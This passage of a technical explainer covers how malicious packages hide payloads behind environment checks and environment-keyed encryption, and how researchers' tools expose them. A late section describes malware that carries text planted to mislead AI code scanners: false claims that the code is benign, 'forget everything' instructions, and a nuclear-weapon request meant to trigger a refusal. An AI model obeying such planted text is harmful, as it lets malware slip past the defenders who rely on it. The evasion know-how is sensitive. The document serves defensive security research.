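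New methods keep finding malicious packages that earlier ones missed. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) scanned new PyPI releases for 90 days with a tool that forces programs past their own conditions. They found 212 unreported malicious packages with more than 91,000 downloads in total. PyGuard found another 219. These totals show that existing collections of malicious packages were incomplete, but not how common environment checks are, since a package may go unreported simply because hardly anyone has looked at it.

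Repeated code distorts these counts too, as it did in the study of malicious agent skills. The 8,543 Python packages contained only 2,283 different pieces of malicious code. A count of packages also doesn't measure the damage each one does. The XZ Utils backdoor would add two releases to a collection, the same as two packages with misspelled names that nobody installed.

The published figures suggest that most known malicious packages do not check their environment, so installing new packages in an ordinary sandbox is an easy test that should expose many of the malicious ones. The figures are not grounds for trusting a particular package because it passed that test.

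A better estimate would require a random sample of everything on a registry, examined by a method that works whether or not the gate is open. This would take a lot of work because malware is so rare. If one package in a thousand is malicious, researchers would have to examine about 100,000 packages to find 100 malicious ones. At ten minutes per package, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. If 2% of malicious packages had a gate, the sample would contain about two packages with one.

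## What can be found by reading the code?

Malicious code that checks its environment on the victim's machine must contain that check, so an analyst can find it by reading the code, without meeting its condition. Legitimate programs also check their environment, so static detection looks for checks connected to potentially harmful actions.

### From a check to an action

Suppose a version of the date package reads the user's name and, if the name is "builder", starts a second program that prints "hello". Starting a program is a sensitive operation, meaning one that malware often needs, like reading credentials or sending data.

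To connect the check to the operation, a static analysis tool first lists every place where the package reads something about its surroundings, such as an environment variable, the host name or the time. It then uses taint analysis to follow each value through the program. The package might copy the user name, convert it to lower case and pass it to another function, so the tool marks every value that comes from the original and notes each condition that uses one. Finally, it finds the code each condition controls and searches that code, and the functions it calls, for sensitive operations.

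Working out what a condition controls takes some logic. Write p for "the user name is builder" and q for "the date is valid", and suppose the package checks the name only after it has accepted the date. It starts the second program if p ∧ q (p and q) is true and skips it if ¬p ∧ q (not p, and q) is true. The two branches then rejoin, and the package prints the date. A tool that simply combined the conditions of both branches would conclude that printing depends on the user name, but the name cancels out:

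- (p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) = q

Without this simplification, the tool could report everything after an environment check as gated. It also has to handle indirect control. For example, the package might use the name only to set a flag, and start the second program much later if the flag is set.

### TriggerScope and what followed

Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope* (2016), applied these steps to Android apps. Most earlier tools looked for suspicious actions, but a logic bomb's action can be perfectly normal for the app. Their example is a navigation app for soldiers that, after a certain date, asks its server for a long route instead of the shortest one. Fratantonio and colleagues therefore concentrated on the check. In their definition, a condition p is a trigger if it is suspicious and controls some piece of code F that is sensitive:

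- trigger(p) = suspicious(p) ∧ there is an F such that sensitive(F) ∧ controls(p, F)

TriggerScope treats a check as suspicious if it is narrow, such as one that compares the current time with a fixed date, the phone's position with a fixed area, or a text message with a fixed phrase. It ignores a game's check that a few seconds have passed. In a compiled app, a date comparison may appear only as an instruction that tests whether a number is zero. TriggerScope recovers the meaning through symbolic execution, which works through the program with labels such as "current time" in place of actual values.

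The table shows how each step reduced the number of false alarms among 9,313 harmless apps.

| What TriggerScope flags | Harmless apps flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any check on time, location or messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Only narrow checks | 462 | 4.96% |
| Only narrow checks that control a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
| The same, without some common harmless patterns | 35 | 0.38% |

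TriggerScope flagged all 14 malicious apps at every step. Two of the 35 apps presumed harmless had backdoors, including one that unlocked the phone for anyone who texted it a particular long string. But 14 is a small sample. A tool that misses one logic bomb in ten would still catch all 14 about 23% of the time.

A later test found a higher false-alarm rate. TriggerScope was not public, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, wrote their own version from the published description. It finished analysing 405,810 apps and flagged about a quarter of them. Even assuming that a flagged app was malicious whenever at least one antivirus product also detected it, 17.2% of all the apps analysed were false alarms. About 98% of the flagged checks concerned time, which legitimate apps also check routinely.

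Samhi and Bartel found several ways to get close to the original false-alarm rate of 0.38%, but each made the tool ignore things that could matter. Examining only code from the app's own package was enough, though in some apps this skipped more than 93% of the code. Removing the 68 most-used operations from the list of sensitive ones also worked, but most of those read device information, write files or communicate with the outside world. When Samhi and Bartel removed operations at random instead, they had to remove over 90% of the list, and the tool then missed 70% to 95% of malicious apps. That range probably overstates the loss in detection, because it counts every malicious app the tool did not flag, and many may contain no logic bomb. The false-alarm result is harder to dismiss. According to Samhi and Bartel, TriggerScope's developers saw no significant problem with the new version,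 so the difference in false-alarm rates may come from details that the original paper left out.

Trigger analysis still helped people decide where to read. When Samhi and Bartel checked 200 apps by hand, the tool's output led them to the malicious code in under two minutes on average.

A second tool replaced the fixed definition of "suspicious" with a learned one. Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Difuzer*, tracked 1,285 ways in which an app can read facts about the phone and its surroundings. They trained their tool on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps, and it flags conditions that look unusual by comparison. One of the features it uses is how much the two branches differ. If A and B are the sets of sensitive operations in the two branches, the difference is:

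- D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the date package, one branch starts a program and the other does nothing sensitive, so D = 1. If both branches did the same sensitive things, D would be 0.

Samhi and colleagues ran Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps and checked 102 of the flagged ones by hand. Difuzer had found a suspicious hidden operation in all but one, a precision of 99%, though only 29.7% of the detections were logic bombs. Since every app in this test was malicious, the 99% does not measure how many false alarms Difuzer would raise on ordinary apps. The approach also depends on gates looking unusual, and the 2026 paper *Beyond Conventional Triggers* describes triggers that blend in with an app's normal sensor use.

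### Comparing a release with the one before

A check that has been in the date package for six years deserves less attention than one added last night. Comparing versions also gives a tool a baseline for each package. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, give the example of jasmin, an old web framework. Its version 0.0.3 collected passwords from web forms, encoded them and sent them to another site along with the user's cookies. Handling passwords, encoding data and reading cookies are ordinary in a web framework, but version 0.0.2 did none of them, and such a small release rarely requires adding all three.

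Sejfia and Schäfer built Amalfi, a detector that uses such changes. It measures features such as network access, process creation and install scripts in each version and subtracts the previous version's values. It also considers the size of the version step and the time since the last release. In one week of 2021 they ran it on 96,287 npm releases and found 95 malicious ones that nobody had reported.

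A new ability in an update is weak evidence of malice by itself. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (Ohm, Pohl and Boes, 2023) studied past updates to the 1,000 npm packages that other packages rely on most. It counted an ability as new if the code used a built-in module or global object that the previous version did not. By that measure, 14.7% of patch releases (usually bug fixes) and 40.2% of minor releases (usually small features) added an ability. At least nine of ten past attacks through updates did too, so checking for new abilities catches most attacks but also flags many legitimate updates.

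A new environment check can have an equally innocent explanation, since a developer may add CI detection to turn off a progress bar. A new check that controls a new network request is harder to explain. Suppose version 2.3.2 of the date package is released as a fix for a leap-year bug, but also reads the host name and makes a network request only on machines with certain names. The bug fix doesn't need the host name or the request, and static analysis can show that the request depends on the check.

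Comparison also works on recorded behaviour. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, run the functions of a Python package that a particular application uses, once in the old version and once in the new. If F(v) is the set of sensitive things that version v does, the result is whatever the new version adds:

- Δ = F(new) \ F(old)

Preflight was tested on four real attacks. In one, on the package LiteLLM, it passed the release for an application that never used the infected part and flagged it for one that did. It raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages, but a tool with a 3% false-alarm rate would also raise none about 5% of the time. Because Preflight runs the code, a payload behind a closed gate would add nothing to Δ, though a comparison of the source would still show the new branch.

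Any comparison needs a clean version to start from. A brand-new package has no earlier version, and if the previous release was already malicious, the comparison may show no change. Amalfi also dismisses an alarm if it can rebuild the release exactly from its public source code, because attackers usually kept malicious code out of that source. Sejfia and Schäfer knew of no exception in 2022. The Miasma worm has since put its payload into projects' public repositories, and a package built from such a repository would match its source exactly.

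### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 releases, of which 10 are malicious and use environment gates. A rule that flags any release adding a network or process call might catch 80% of the malicious releases but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. It would raise 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only 1.6% of alarms would be correct. Checking every alarm for ten minutes would take about 85 hours.

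The second signal in this example is a new environment check, which appears in 70% of the malicious releases and 10% of the harmless ones. The figures in the table depend on the assumption that the two signals are independent within each group.

| Flag a release if it has… | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network or process calls | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| A new environment check | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |
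| Either | 9.4 | 1,449 | 0.6% |
| Both | 5.6 | 50 | 10% |

Requiring both signals removes 90% of the first rule's false alarms and loses 30% of its true ones. Write d for the share of malicious releases that show a signal and f for the share of harmless ones. Each independent signal then multiplies the odds that a release is malicious by d/f:

- odds after = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂)

The odds start at 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The new calls multiply them by 16 and the new check by 7, which gives 112 to 999, or a probability of about 10%.

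Real signals are rarely independent. A harmless release that adds a large feature may well include both new calls and a new check. If 40% of the harmless releases with new calls also had a new check, instead of 10%, the combined rule would raise 200 false alarms and only 2.7% of its alarms would be correct. Flagging a release only when the new check controls whether the new call runs should remove many of these false alarms.

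A scanner that flags code only if it contains an environment check would also miss malware without one, which includes most of the malicious packages defenders have caught. It is safer to use environment checks to decide which alarms to read first than to discard the alarms that lack them.

Amalfi combines many signals to detect malicious packages. One of its three classifiers raised more than 900 false alarms on the first day. Sejfia and Schäfer retrained it daily on what they had learned, and on the seventh day it found 18 malicious releases among 17,063, with eight false alarms. But many of those 18 were copies of the same malware, and in a separate test on labelled packages the classifier caught only 43% of the malicious ones.

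The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how much there is to check. *One Detector Fits All* reports that a company monitoring only the 1,596 packages it used set its detector to a 10% rate and had to review 1.24 false alarms a day on average.

### Code that leaves nothing to read

Obfuscation thwarts some ways of reading code more easily than others. Difuzer flagged an Android app that quit if the phone's model name contained the word "Emulator". The app stored that word in encrypted form, so a text search for it would have found nothing. Difuzer could still trace the model name to a condition that decided whether the app kept running.

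A reader can no longer follow the code when the program turns data into code as it runs. In the event-stream attack, the package decrypted a string and executed it. A malicious version of eslint-scope, another npm package, downloaded its payload and executed it. A reader could see the download but not the downloaded code, as with any payload kept on a server.

The instruction to run unseen code is still evidence, particularly if it is new to the package. According to Sejfia and Schäfer, eslint-scope had never generated code at run time or used an install script before the malicious release. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that a tightly controlled app store could treat such techniques as suspicious in themselves. A public registry has less freedom to do so, because many legitimate JavaScript packages contain code that developers have minified, or compressed for speed, which also makes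 it hard to read.

Some programs are readable but take too long to analyse. Samhi and Bartel's tool failed on about 20% of apps because it crashed or exceeded its one-hour limit, and its running time rose steeply with the number of objects and branches in the app. They note that a developer could add useless objects to slow the analysis. A scanner should therefore report a timeout as an unfinished analysis, not as a clean result.

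### Review by language models

Reviewers can use a language model to find code that doesn't make sense for the package it is in. Fixed rules require somebody to list the suspicious checks in advance. A model can flag a date formatter that reads the host name even if nobody listed that check, and generate an explanation that a human reviewer can verify.

Having a model read every file is expensive, so some systems run cheaper tools first. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, a 2024 study, tested a static pre-screen that leaves the model fewer files to read. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas described a pipeline that collects more than 30 weighted warning signs and gives them to a model, which either marks the package as malware or sends it to a researcher. In March 2025, the speakers reported over 600 malicious packages, which the pipeline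 had detected an average of five minutes after publication.

Models also fail in ways that simpler tools do not. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings in *Sorry, I can't help with that* and found that more reasoning did not guarantee better analysis. Jandali and colleagues asked a model for a final verdict on each of their five test cases, but every request exceeded the model's input limit, so Preflight fell back on fixed rules. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) finds that familiar-looking code can mislead a model even when the code contains no instructions addressed to it.

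### Text planted for the reviewer

Attackers have also begun adding text to their programs to influence models that read the code without running it. Such a model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, so it may mistake a sentence in the file for an instruction. The planted text is not an environment gate, because it does nothing when the program runs.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, Cisco Talos, October 2026) examined 84 such samples from four malware families. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its script begins with a comment telling AI tools that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. The most effective techniques steered the result in the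 attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs.

Other planted text is meant to make the model stop its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script includes a comment requesting help building a nuclear weapon, apparently to trigger a refusal from an AI scanner before it reaches the malicious code. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, probably to fill the model's input before the malicious part.

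The security company Koi found a simpler attempt in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking tool. The package contained a sentence that the program never used. It told the reader to forget everything it knew and claimed that the code was legitimate. An install script sent all the machine's environment variables to the attacker. Koi does not know whether the sentence fooled any scanner, but it caused Koi's own scanner to flag the package.

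The same package shows why version comparison needs an older version that is known to be clean. An automated scan had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but npm left it up and the attacker kept publishing. Koi says version 1.2.1 behaved identically, so comparing the two would have revealed no new theft. The databases that listed the old version also had no warning about the new one.

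Text planted to sway an AI scanner can backfire because it has to be readable, and honest developers have little reason to tell a scanner what to conclude. The website The Tech Panda describes a case, found by the security company Check Point, in which the model classified the file as malicious and cited the attempted manipulation. Fetterman advises treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. To apply this, a scanner can search for text addressed to AI tools before the model processes the file, and send any match to a person regardless of the model's verdict.

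This matters most where a model can dismiss alarms. Suppose a model reviews the 8 true and 500 false alarms from the first rule above. It dismisses 95% of the false ones, leaving 25, and keeps 90% of the true ones, or about 7. If every malicious release contained text that changed a correct verdict 35% of the time, fewer than 5 true alarms would remain. The model would still save reviewers a great deal of work, but attackers could sometimes remove their own packages from the list. A separate search for such text catches some of these packages and takes little effort.

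Scanners should handle refusals similarly. If a scanner records "no malware found" when the model refuses, the nuclear-weapon comment has worked. The scanner should instead send the file to another model or a person, and do the same if the model runs out of space or returns an error. Real malware can also trigger a model's safety rules without any planted text, which is why Cisco Talos argues that organisations should be able to choose their own guardrails. A refusal does not prove that a file is malicious, but it is suspicious when the package has an ordinary purpose, such as formatting dates.

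## Can analysis force a hidden payload to run?

Analysts can often make a payload run on a machine that fails its environment checks. They can change what the program has read about its surroundings, calculate values that would satisfy the checks, or override the checks. All three methods fail against a payload whose decryption key comes from the target machine, because reaching the code that decrypts the payload does not supply the key.

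### A toy program with three checks

Suppose the date package reads three facts about its surroundings when it starts, and adds "hello" to its output only if all three are right. Write f = 1 if a file called party.txt exists and f = 0 if it does not, d for the day of the month and u for the user name. The gate is:

- g(e) = 1, if f = 1 and 2d + 1 = 19 and u = "builder"
- g(e) = 0 otherwise

The checks are nested, so the package tests the day only if the file exists, and the user name only if the day is right. The arithmetic in the second check stands in for the calculations that real programs do on their inputs. The analyst's sandbox doesn't have the file, the date there is the 14th, and the user name is "analyst". An ordinary run therefore fails the first check and prints only the date.

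Guessing the right combination would be slow. There are about 8 billion possible names of seven lower-case letters. With 31 days and two states of the file, that makes about 500 billion combinations, and only one of them makes the program print "hello".

### Returning to a saved snapshot

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a system that follows more than one path through a program. The system runs Windows malware in an emulator and labels the values that the malware reads from the clock, files, the network and similar sources. When a condition depends on a labelled value, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory and lets the program continue. When that path ends, the system restores the snapshot, changes the value so that the condition has the opposite result, and resumes the program.

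In the toy program, the first path fails the file check and ends after printing the date. The system goes back, sets f to 1 and reaches the day check, which also fails. It goes back again, solves 2d + 1 = 19 and sets d to 9. It goes back a third time and changes the user name to "builder", and the program prints "hello". After four paths and three snapshots, the analyst has the payload and the conditions that trigger it.

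The program may have copied the day elsewhere or used it in a calculation, so when the system changes the day, it must also update every related value. It records the links between these values as linear equations. On the last path, the package therefore prints the 9th, as it would on a real target.

Moser and colleagues tested 308 malware samples from an antivirus company. Of these, 172 had a condition that depended on labelled input, and in 151 of those, following other paths increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%. They conclude that almost half of the samples contained significant hidden functionality. That is a generous reading, because extra code isn't necessarily harmful, but some of it was clearly important. The worm Plexus.B ran its payload only if its file name contained "upu.exe", and following the other path exposed about 35 times as much code as an ordinary run.

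The main difficulty is the number of paths. Three nested checks produce only four paths, but n independent checks in a row can produce 2ⁿ. Thirty such checks can produce more than a billion paths, which would take 34 years to run at one second each. This growth is called path explosion. Moser and colleagues stopped each path after 20 seconds and each sample after 100 seconds, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when their time ran out.

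The system also could not handle conditions that its linear equations could not express, such as those involving operations on individual bits. If a program checked that it had a valid memory address, the system supplied a made-up one that passed the check, but the program usually crashed when it used that address. Any later code on that path stayed hidden.

### Solving for the condition

*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) describes MineSweeper, a tool that uses symbolic execution, as TriggerScope does, but also runs the hidden code. MineSweeper builds a formula for each path, leaving selected inputs as unknowns. A separate program, called a solver, then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, MineSweeper runs the original malware again and supplies those values whenever the malware reads those inputs.

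For the toy program, the formula for the path to "hello" is the gate's condition, and the solver returns f = 1, d = 9 and u = "builder". The analyst can then create the file, set the clock and user name to match, and watch the program run normally. If a path required the day to be both 9 and 10, the solver would find no solution and MineSweeper would drop the path.

Brumley and colleagues tried MineSweeper on four programs.

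| Program | What MineSweeper found | Conditions explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSky, an email worm | An attack on 26 February 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 minutes |
| MyDoom, an email worm | Attacks on 1 and 3 February 2004, and a stop date of 12 February | 11 | 28 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | A keyword in a window's title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, a network attack tool | The commands it obeys | 14 | 21 minutes |

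MineSweeper found every trigger that earlier analysts had documented in these programs. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a test on four well-known programs is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on new malware. The times were short partly because at most 0.005% of instructions depended on the chosen inputs and needed symbolic treatment. The rest ran normally.

For the keylogger, MineSweeper at first explored the search for the keyword one letter at a time, so Brumley and colleagues wrote a short summary for it of what the search function does. They also note that no tool can find every trigger in every program. Such a tool would solve the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

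A more practical obstacle is a hash function, which turns a value into a fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the toy program stored only the hash of "builder" and compared it with the hash of the user name, the solver could not feasibly calculate the name. Brumley and colleagues suggest that the tool could continue past the comparison without solving it, so the analyst would see what the code does without knowing what activates it.

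### Overriding the condition

Forced execution applies that idea to every kind of condition. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that first runs a program normally, then runs it again with selected conditions reversed, regardless of what the program has read. On the toy program, X-Force needs four runs: the normal one, then runs that override the first check, the first two, and all three. The last run prints "hello", and would do so even if the third check used a hash.

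X-Force changes the outcome of a check but not the value being checked, so the package prints "hello" next to the 14th, which it would never do on a real machine. The table compares the three methods on the original toy program.

| Method | Output | What the analyst learns about the gate | Where the method breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved snapshots | 9th, hello | The file, day and name it needs | Too many paths, or a condition it cannot solve |
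| Symbolic execution | 9th, hello | The file, day and name it needs | Formulas that are too hard or take too long |
| Forced execution | 14th, hello | Which checks stood in the way | Missing data and impossible states |

Suppose the package read its greeting from party.txt instead of storing it. A forced run would get past the first check and then try to read a file that isn't there. X-Force would supply random contents, so the analyst would learn that the package prints something from the file, but not what the real greeting is. Similarly, when a program uses an invalid memory address, X-Force sets aside memory and corrects the address and any others that depend on it, so the program can continue.

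Peng and colleagues limit path explosion in X-Force by covering each branch once instead of trying every combination. For 30 independent checks, that takes 31 runs instead of about a billion. This approach can miss behaviour that depends on a particular combination of branches. On a test version of the Perl interpreter, X-Force reached 33,643 instructions, while ordinary test inputs reached 55,964. The interpreter builds a detailed structure from the Perl code it reads, and forcing individual branches does not build a useful one.

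Forced execution was also slow. On a set of ordinary programs, X-Force took on average 473 times as long as the monitoring tool it was built on, so a program that ran for one second under that tool alone would take about eight minutes.

Peng and colleagues also tested ten malware samples. One, a password stealer, seemed harmless on an automated analysis service because it checked for saved browser passwords and found none. After 30 runs, X-Force had revealed that it stole passwords from two browsers. Another sample took 800 runs and about five hours. X-Force revealed commands that an earlier report had missed, including one to delete every file on the disk, even though the attackers' server was no longer online.

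The second case also shows that the method is dangerous, because the forced code really runs. For malware, Peng and colleagues made X-Force skip the system function that deletes files. Nobody can list every harmful function in advance, so analysts also need an isolated, disposable machine.

### PyFEX and evasive Python code

Wang and colleagues adapted forced execution to Python in a tool called PyFEX, which they used to find 212 unreported malicious packages on PyPI. They built it into the standard Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, so it handles both source code and compiled programs, and it can force conditions inside code that a package decrypts while running.

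At each condition, PyFEX splits the program into two processes. One follows the real outcome and the other takes the opposite branch. For example, if the machine has less than 4 GB of memory, the PyLocky ransomware sleeps for 9,999 seconds (nearly three hours). PyFEX also follows the branch without the sleep, so it reaches the rest of the program immediately.

PyFEX replaces missing data with synthetic objects, which accept any operation and record where they came from. Suppose a program looks for a login token for the chat service Discord, uses it to fetch the victim's details and sends them to a server. In a sandbox with no token, an ordinary run would stop at the first step. PyFEX substitutes a synthetic object, and its final log shows that data from the token file would have gone to the attacker. This mattered in the tests because only 29 of the attackers' servers that Wang and colleagues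 found in the packages were still reachable.

PyFEX limits the number of processes by merging two paths when they rejoin. One process continues and keeps the other's values as alternatives. A program that checks three times whether it is on Windows, macOS or Linux has 27 possible paths, but its branches rejoin after each check. Merging reduced the average number of processes per package from 955 to 44. The 955 excludes 73 packages that would have needed more than 100,000 processes without merging. One package, a fake calculator called ressy, had 10,405 "if" statements in a single function, and PyFEX analysed it with at most three processes at once.

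A merged process can hold values from several branches that no single machine would take together. Its log is therefore better evidence of what the code can do than of what it would do to a particular victim.

PyFEX also calls functions that went unused during the run, in case one of them hides a payload. This increased the number of statements executed by 47%, more than any other feature did. In packages with evasion techniques, forcing conditions added only about 20 statements and 17 function calls on average. But a few lines are enough to steal a password, so these counts don't measure how much each feature matters.

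### How well PyFEX detects malware

Wang and colleagues built PyFEXScan, which uses GPT-4.1 mini to classify packages as malicious or harmless from PyFEX's logs. To test it, they started with 10,920 packages from existing malware collections. They removed 112 that they judged harmless, including 53 that only printed text, and then removed near-identical copies, which left 2,961. They added the same number of popular harmless packages.

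| Tool | Malicious packages caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PyFEXScan | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Malguard | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| EA4MP | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Package Analysis, code and behaviour | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| GuardDog | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Bandit4Mal | 71.8% | 83.8% |
| Package Analysis, behaviour only | 45.2% | 50.0% |

Package Analysis, the Open Source Security Foundation's sandbox, did no better than chance when using only the recorded behaviour, even though the model reading its results, GPT-5, was more capable than PyFEXScan's. This suggests that the quality of the log mattered more than the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the sandbox's low score to the 59% of packages that either check their environment or keep malicious code in functions that a normal test never calls. Because that figure combines both groups, the result doesn't show how much environment checks alone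 lowered the score.

PyFEXScan's near-perfect score may be slightly inflated. Wang and colleagues found the 112 wrong labels by examining cases where their own tool disagreed with the collection, so they could have missed wrong labels that matched the tool's output. The collections' maintainers confirmed the corrections, and PyFEXScan's lead over the other tools is too large for missed errors to explain.

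The 59% is also far higher than the 1.3% of npm packages in which Guo and colleagues found environment detection. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The PyFEX figure includes code that waits for someone to call a particular function, and 486 of the packages checked the operating system, perhaps only for compatibility. Another 664 looked for installed software such as Telegram, perhaps only to find something to steal. Narrower checks were less common: 206 packages (7%) looked for debugging tools and 184 (6%) for signs of a sandbox. Both shares are still well above the npm figure. Removing copies would raise the shares if attackers mostly copy simple malware, and running the code can reveal checks that are invisible in the original files.

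PyFEX also analysed 417 malicious programs compiled from Python. It exposed some behaviour in 409, and the other eight were broken or empty. None of the other tools could detect malware in these files, mostly because they were designed for source code. The test included no harmless programs, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

In the 90-day trial on new PyPI releases, PyFEXScan examined 50,427 packages and flagged 222, ten of them false alarms. In eight of these, the model's explanation correctly described the package as harmless, but its verdict was "malicious". The other two were security-testing tools in which PyFEX had called functions containing example attacks. The test above had a higher false-alarm rate, probably because it used popular packages, as the npm study did. At that rate, the trial would have produced about 450 false alarms.

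PyFEXScan also did not flag some packages that PyPI removed, including programs that check which names on a long list have Instagram accounts. PyFEX had recorded this activity, but the model did not classify it as malicious, so better execution would not have fixed the error.

Each analysis took 75 seconds on average. At that speed, one machine analyzing one package at a time would need about 44 days for all the packages in the trial, so a registry could run such a tool on every release.

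PyFEX cannot force branches in parts of a package written in languages such as C, though it records the calls that Python code makes to those parts. It also cannot reveal an encrypted payload if the key is unavailable, for instance because the server that supplied it has shut down.

### When the environment supplies the key

Now change the toy program so that it contains neither the word "hello" nor a check of the user name. Write P for the payload, H for a hash function and E for encryption. The author calculates a key K from the target's user name and puts only the encrypted text C in the package:

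- K = H("builder")
- C = E(K, P)

When the package runs, it hashes the current user name and tries to decrypt the ciphertext C with the result. On the target's machine, decryption produces "hello". In the sandbox, where the user name is "analyst", the package uses H("analyst") as the key and decryption produces nonsense. This is an environment-keyed payload. Forced execution can carry the program through the decryption step, but neither branch of a condition contains the payload. A snapshot system can change the user name, but it has no equation to solve for the right one.

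*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed this technique largely for legitimate uses. In one example, an inventor wants to search a patent database without revealing the invention to the database's owner. The search program hashes every five-word phrase in the database and can decrypt its instructions only when it finds the right one. Riordan and Schneier also foresaw a "directed virus" that would hash the names of machines on the local network and decrypt its instructions only inside one company.

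A program of this kind may need to recognise the right value v before it decrypts anything. In one of Riordan and Schneier's designs, it carries a second hash, M:

- M = H(H(v))
- K = H(v)

The program takes each value it finds, hashes it twice, and compares the result with M. If they match, the first hash is the key, K. An analyst who reads M cannot work backwards to K, but can use M to test guesses.

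In *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) automated the idea to show how it could defeat path exploration, symbolic execution and forced execution. Their tool takes a program's source code and finds code that runs only for a particular input. It encrypts that code with a key derived from the input and then removes the key. In tests on existing malware, the tool hid a significant portion of the triggered code.

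Not every gate can work this way, because a key needs an exact value. The condition "the user name is builder" supplies one, but "the machine has at least 4 GB of memory" is true of many values, and "no debugger is running" supplies none. The technique therefore suits target gates much better than avoidance gates. It can also fail for the attacker, because renaming the computer or editing the project description leaves the payload locked.

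A time gate can also use a key, if a server releases it only after a certain date. Setting the sandbox's clock forward would then not unlock the payload. But Riordan and Schneier point out that the server's operator could help an analyst, or a court could order the operator to produce the key.

### How long guessing takes

If analysts cannot observe the right value, they can try likely ones. Write N for the number of candidates and r for the number they can test each second. Testing all of them takes:

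- t = N / r

On average the right value turns up about halfway through. The table uses a rate of a million guesses a second.

| Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|
| 2²⁰, about a million | About one second |
| 2⁴⁰, about a trillion | 13 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | About 585,000 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

A system a million times faster would reduce the third case to about seven months, but the last would still take 10¹⁹ years.

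N is the number of values that the property could plausibly have, which may be far smaller than the number of possible keys. Searching every 128-bit key is infeasible, but if the key comes from a user name of seven lower-case letters, there are only 8 billion names to try, which takes a little over two hours.

Combining several properties makes guessing much harder for an analyst. Riordan and Schneier suggest using several machine names from inside the target's network. Suppose the malware uses three names and the company has 1,000 machines. Malware inside the company can limit its search to those 1,000 names, so it needs to test at most a billion ordered sets of three, which takes about 17 minutes at the same rate. An analyst who doesn't have the list and has to consider a billion possible names faces 10²⁷ sets, which would take about 30 trillion years.

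### Why event-stream opened and Gauss did not

In 2018, a new maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with nearly two million downloads a week, added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which contained an encrypted payload. When npm runs one of a project's scripts, it puts the project's description into an environment variable, and the malicious code used this text as the decryption key. In almost every project, the decryption failed without any visible error.

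Developers became suspicious after the decryption step used an outdated function that triggered a warning. They could see from the code that the key was a project's description, but not which project's. They could collect the descriptions of public npm packages and try each one. The key was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of a wallet application called Copay. The decrypted code tampered with Copay's build so that the finished application would steal from customers with large balances.

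The encryption used 256-bit keys, far too many to search one by one. But npm had fewer than a million packages at the time, so the candidates would have fitted into the first row of the table. If the target had been a private project with an unusual description, the candidates would not have included it.

Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky found in 2012, infected machines mostly in Lebanon. It carried an encrypted payload and derived the key from two things on the victim's machine: an entry in the list of folders that Windows searches for programs, and the name of an item in the folder where programs are installed. It tried every pair. It accepted only item names that began with certain characters, mainly ones outside the basic Latin alphabet, so the target may have had software with an Arabic or Hebrew name.

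Gauss also hashed each pair 10,000 times before checking it. A machine with 30 search folders and 100 installed programs has at most 3,000 pairs, which require 30 million hashes, or half a minute at a million hashes a second. At the same speed, an outsider guessing pairs can test only 100 a second instead of a million, so a trillion candidate pairs would take more than 300 years instead of 12 days.

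Faster hardware can make up for the repeated hashing, but the search will still fail if the right name isn't on the list. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. No decrypted copy appears to have become public since.

### What the encryption cannot hide

The malware must still contain the encrypted data and the instructions for deriving the key. From these instructions, an analyst can learn which property to investigate, even if its value is unknown. The property was the project description in event-stream and folder names in Gauss. An organisation that thinks it might be the target can run the derivation on its own values, which is much easier than guessing everyone else's.

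Riordan and Schneier accept that anyone with both the program and the environment it looks for can recover everything. An investigator on an infected target may therefore find the missing value there or capture the decrypted payload in memory. Testing the program elsewhere may also reveal either one if the test environment happens to contain the right value.

Static analysis can follow a value from the environment into a key, then into a decryption function, and then into a function that runs code. Wang and colleagues could not see the payloads of several malicious packages, but identified them from a similar sequence, in which a program fetched data from a server, used it to decrypt something and ran the result.

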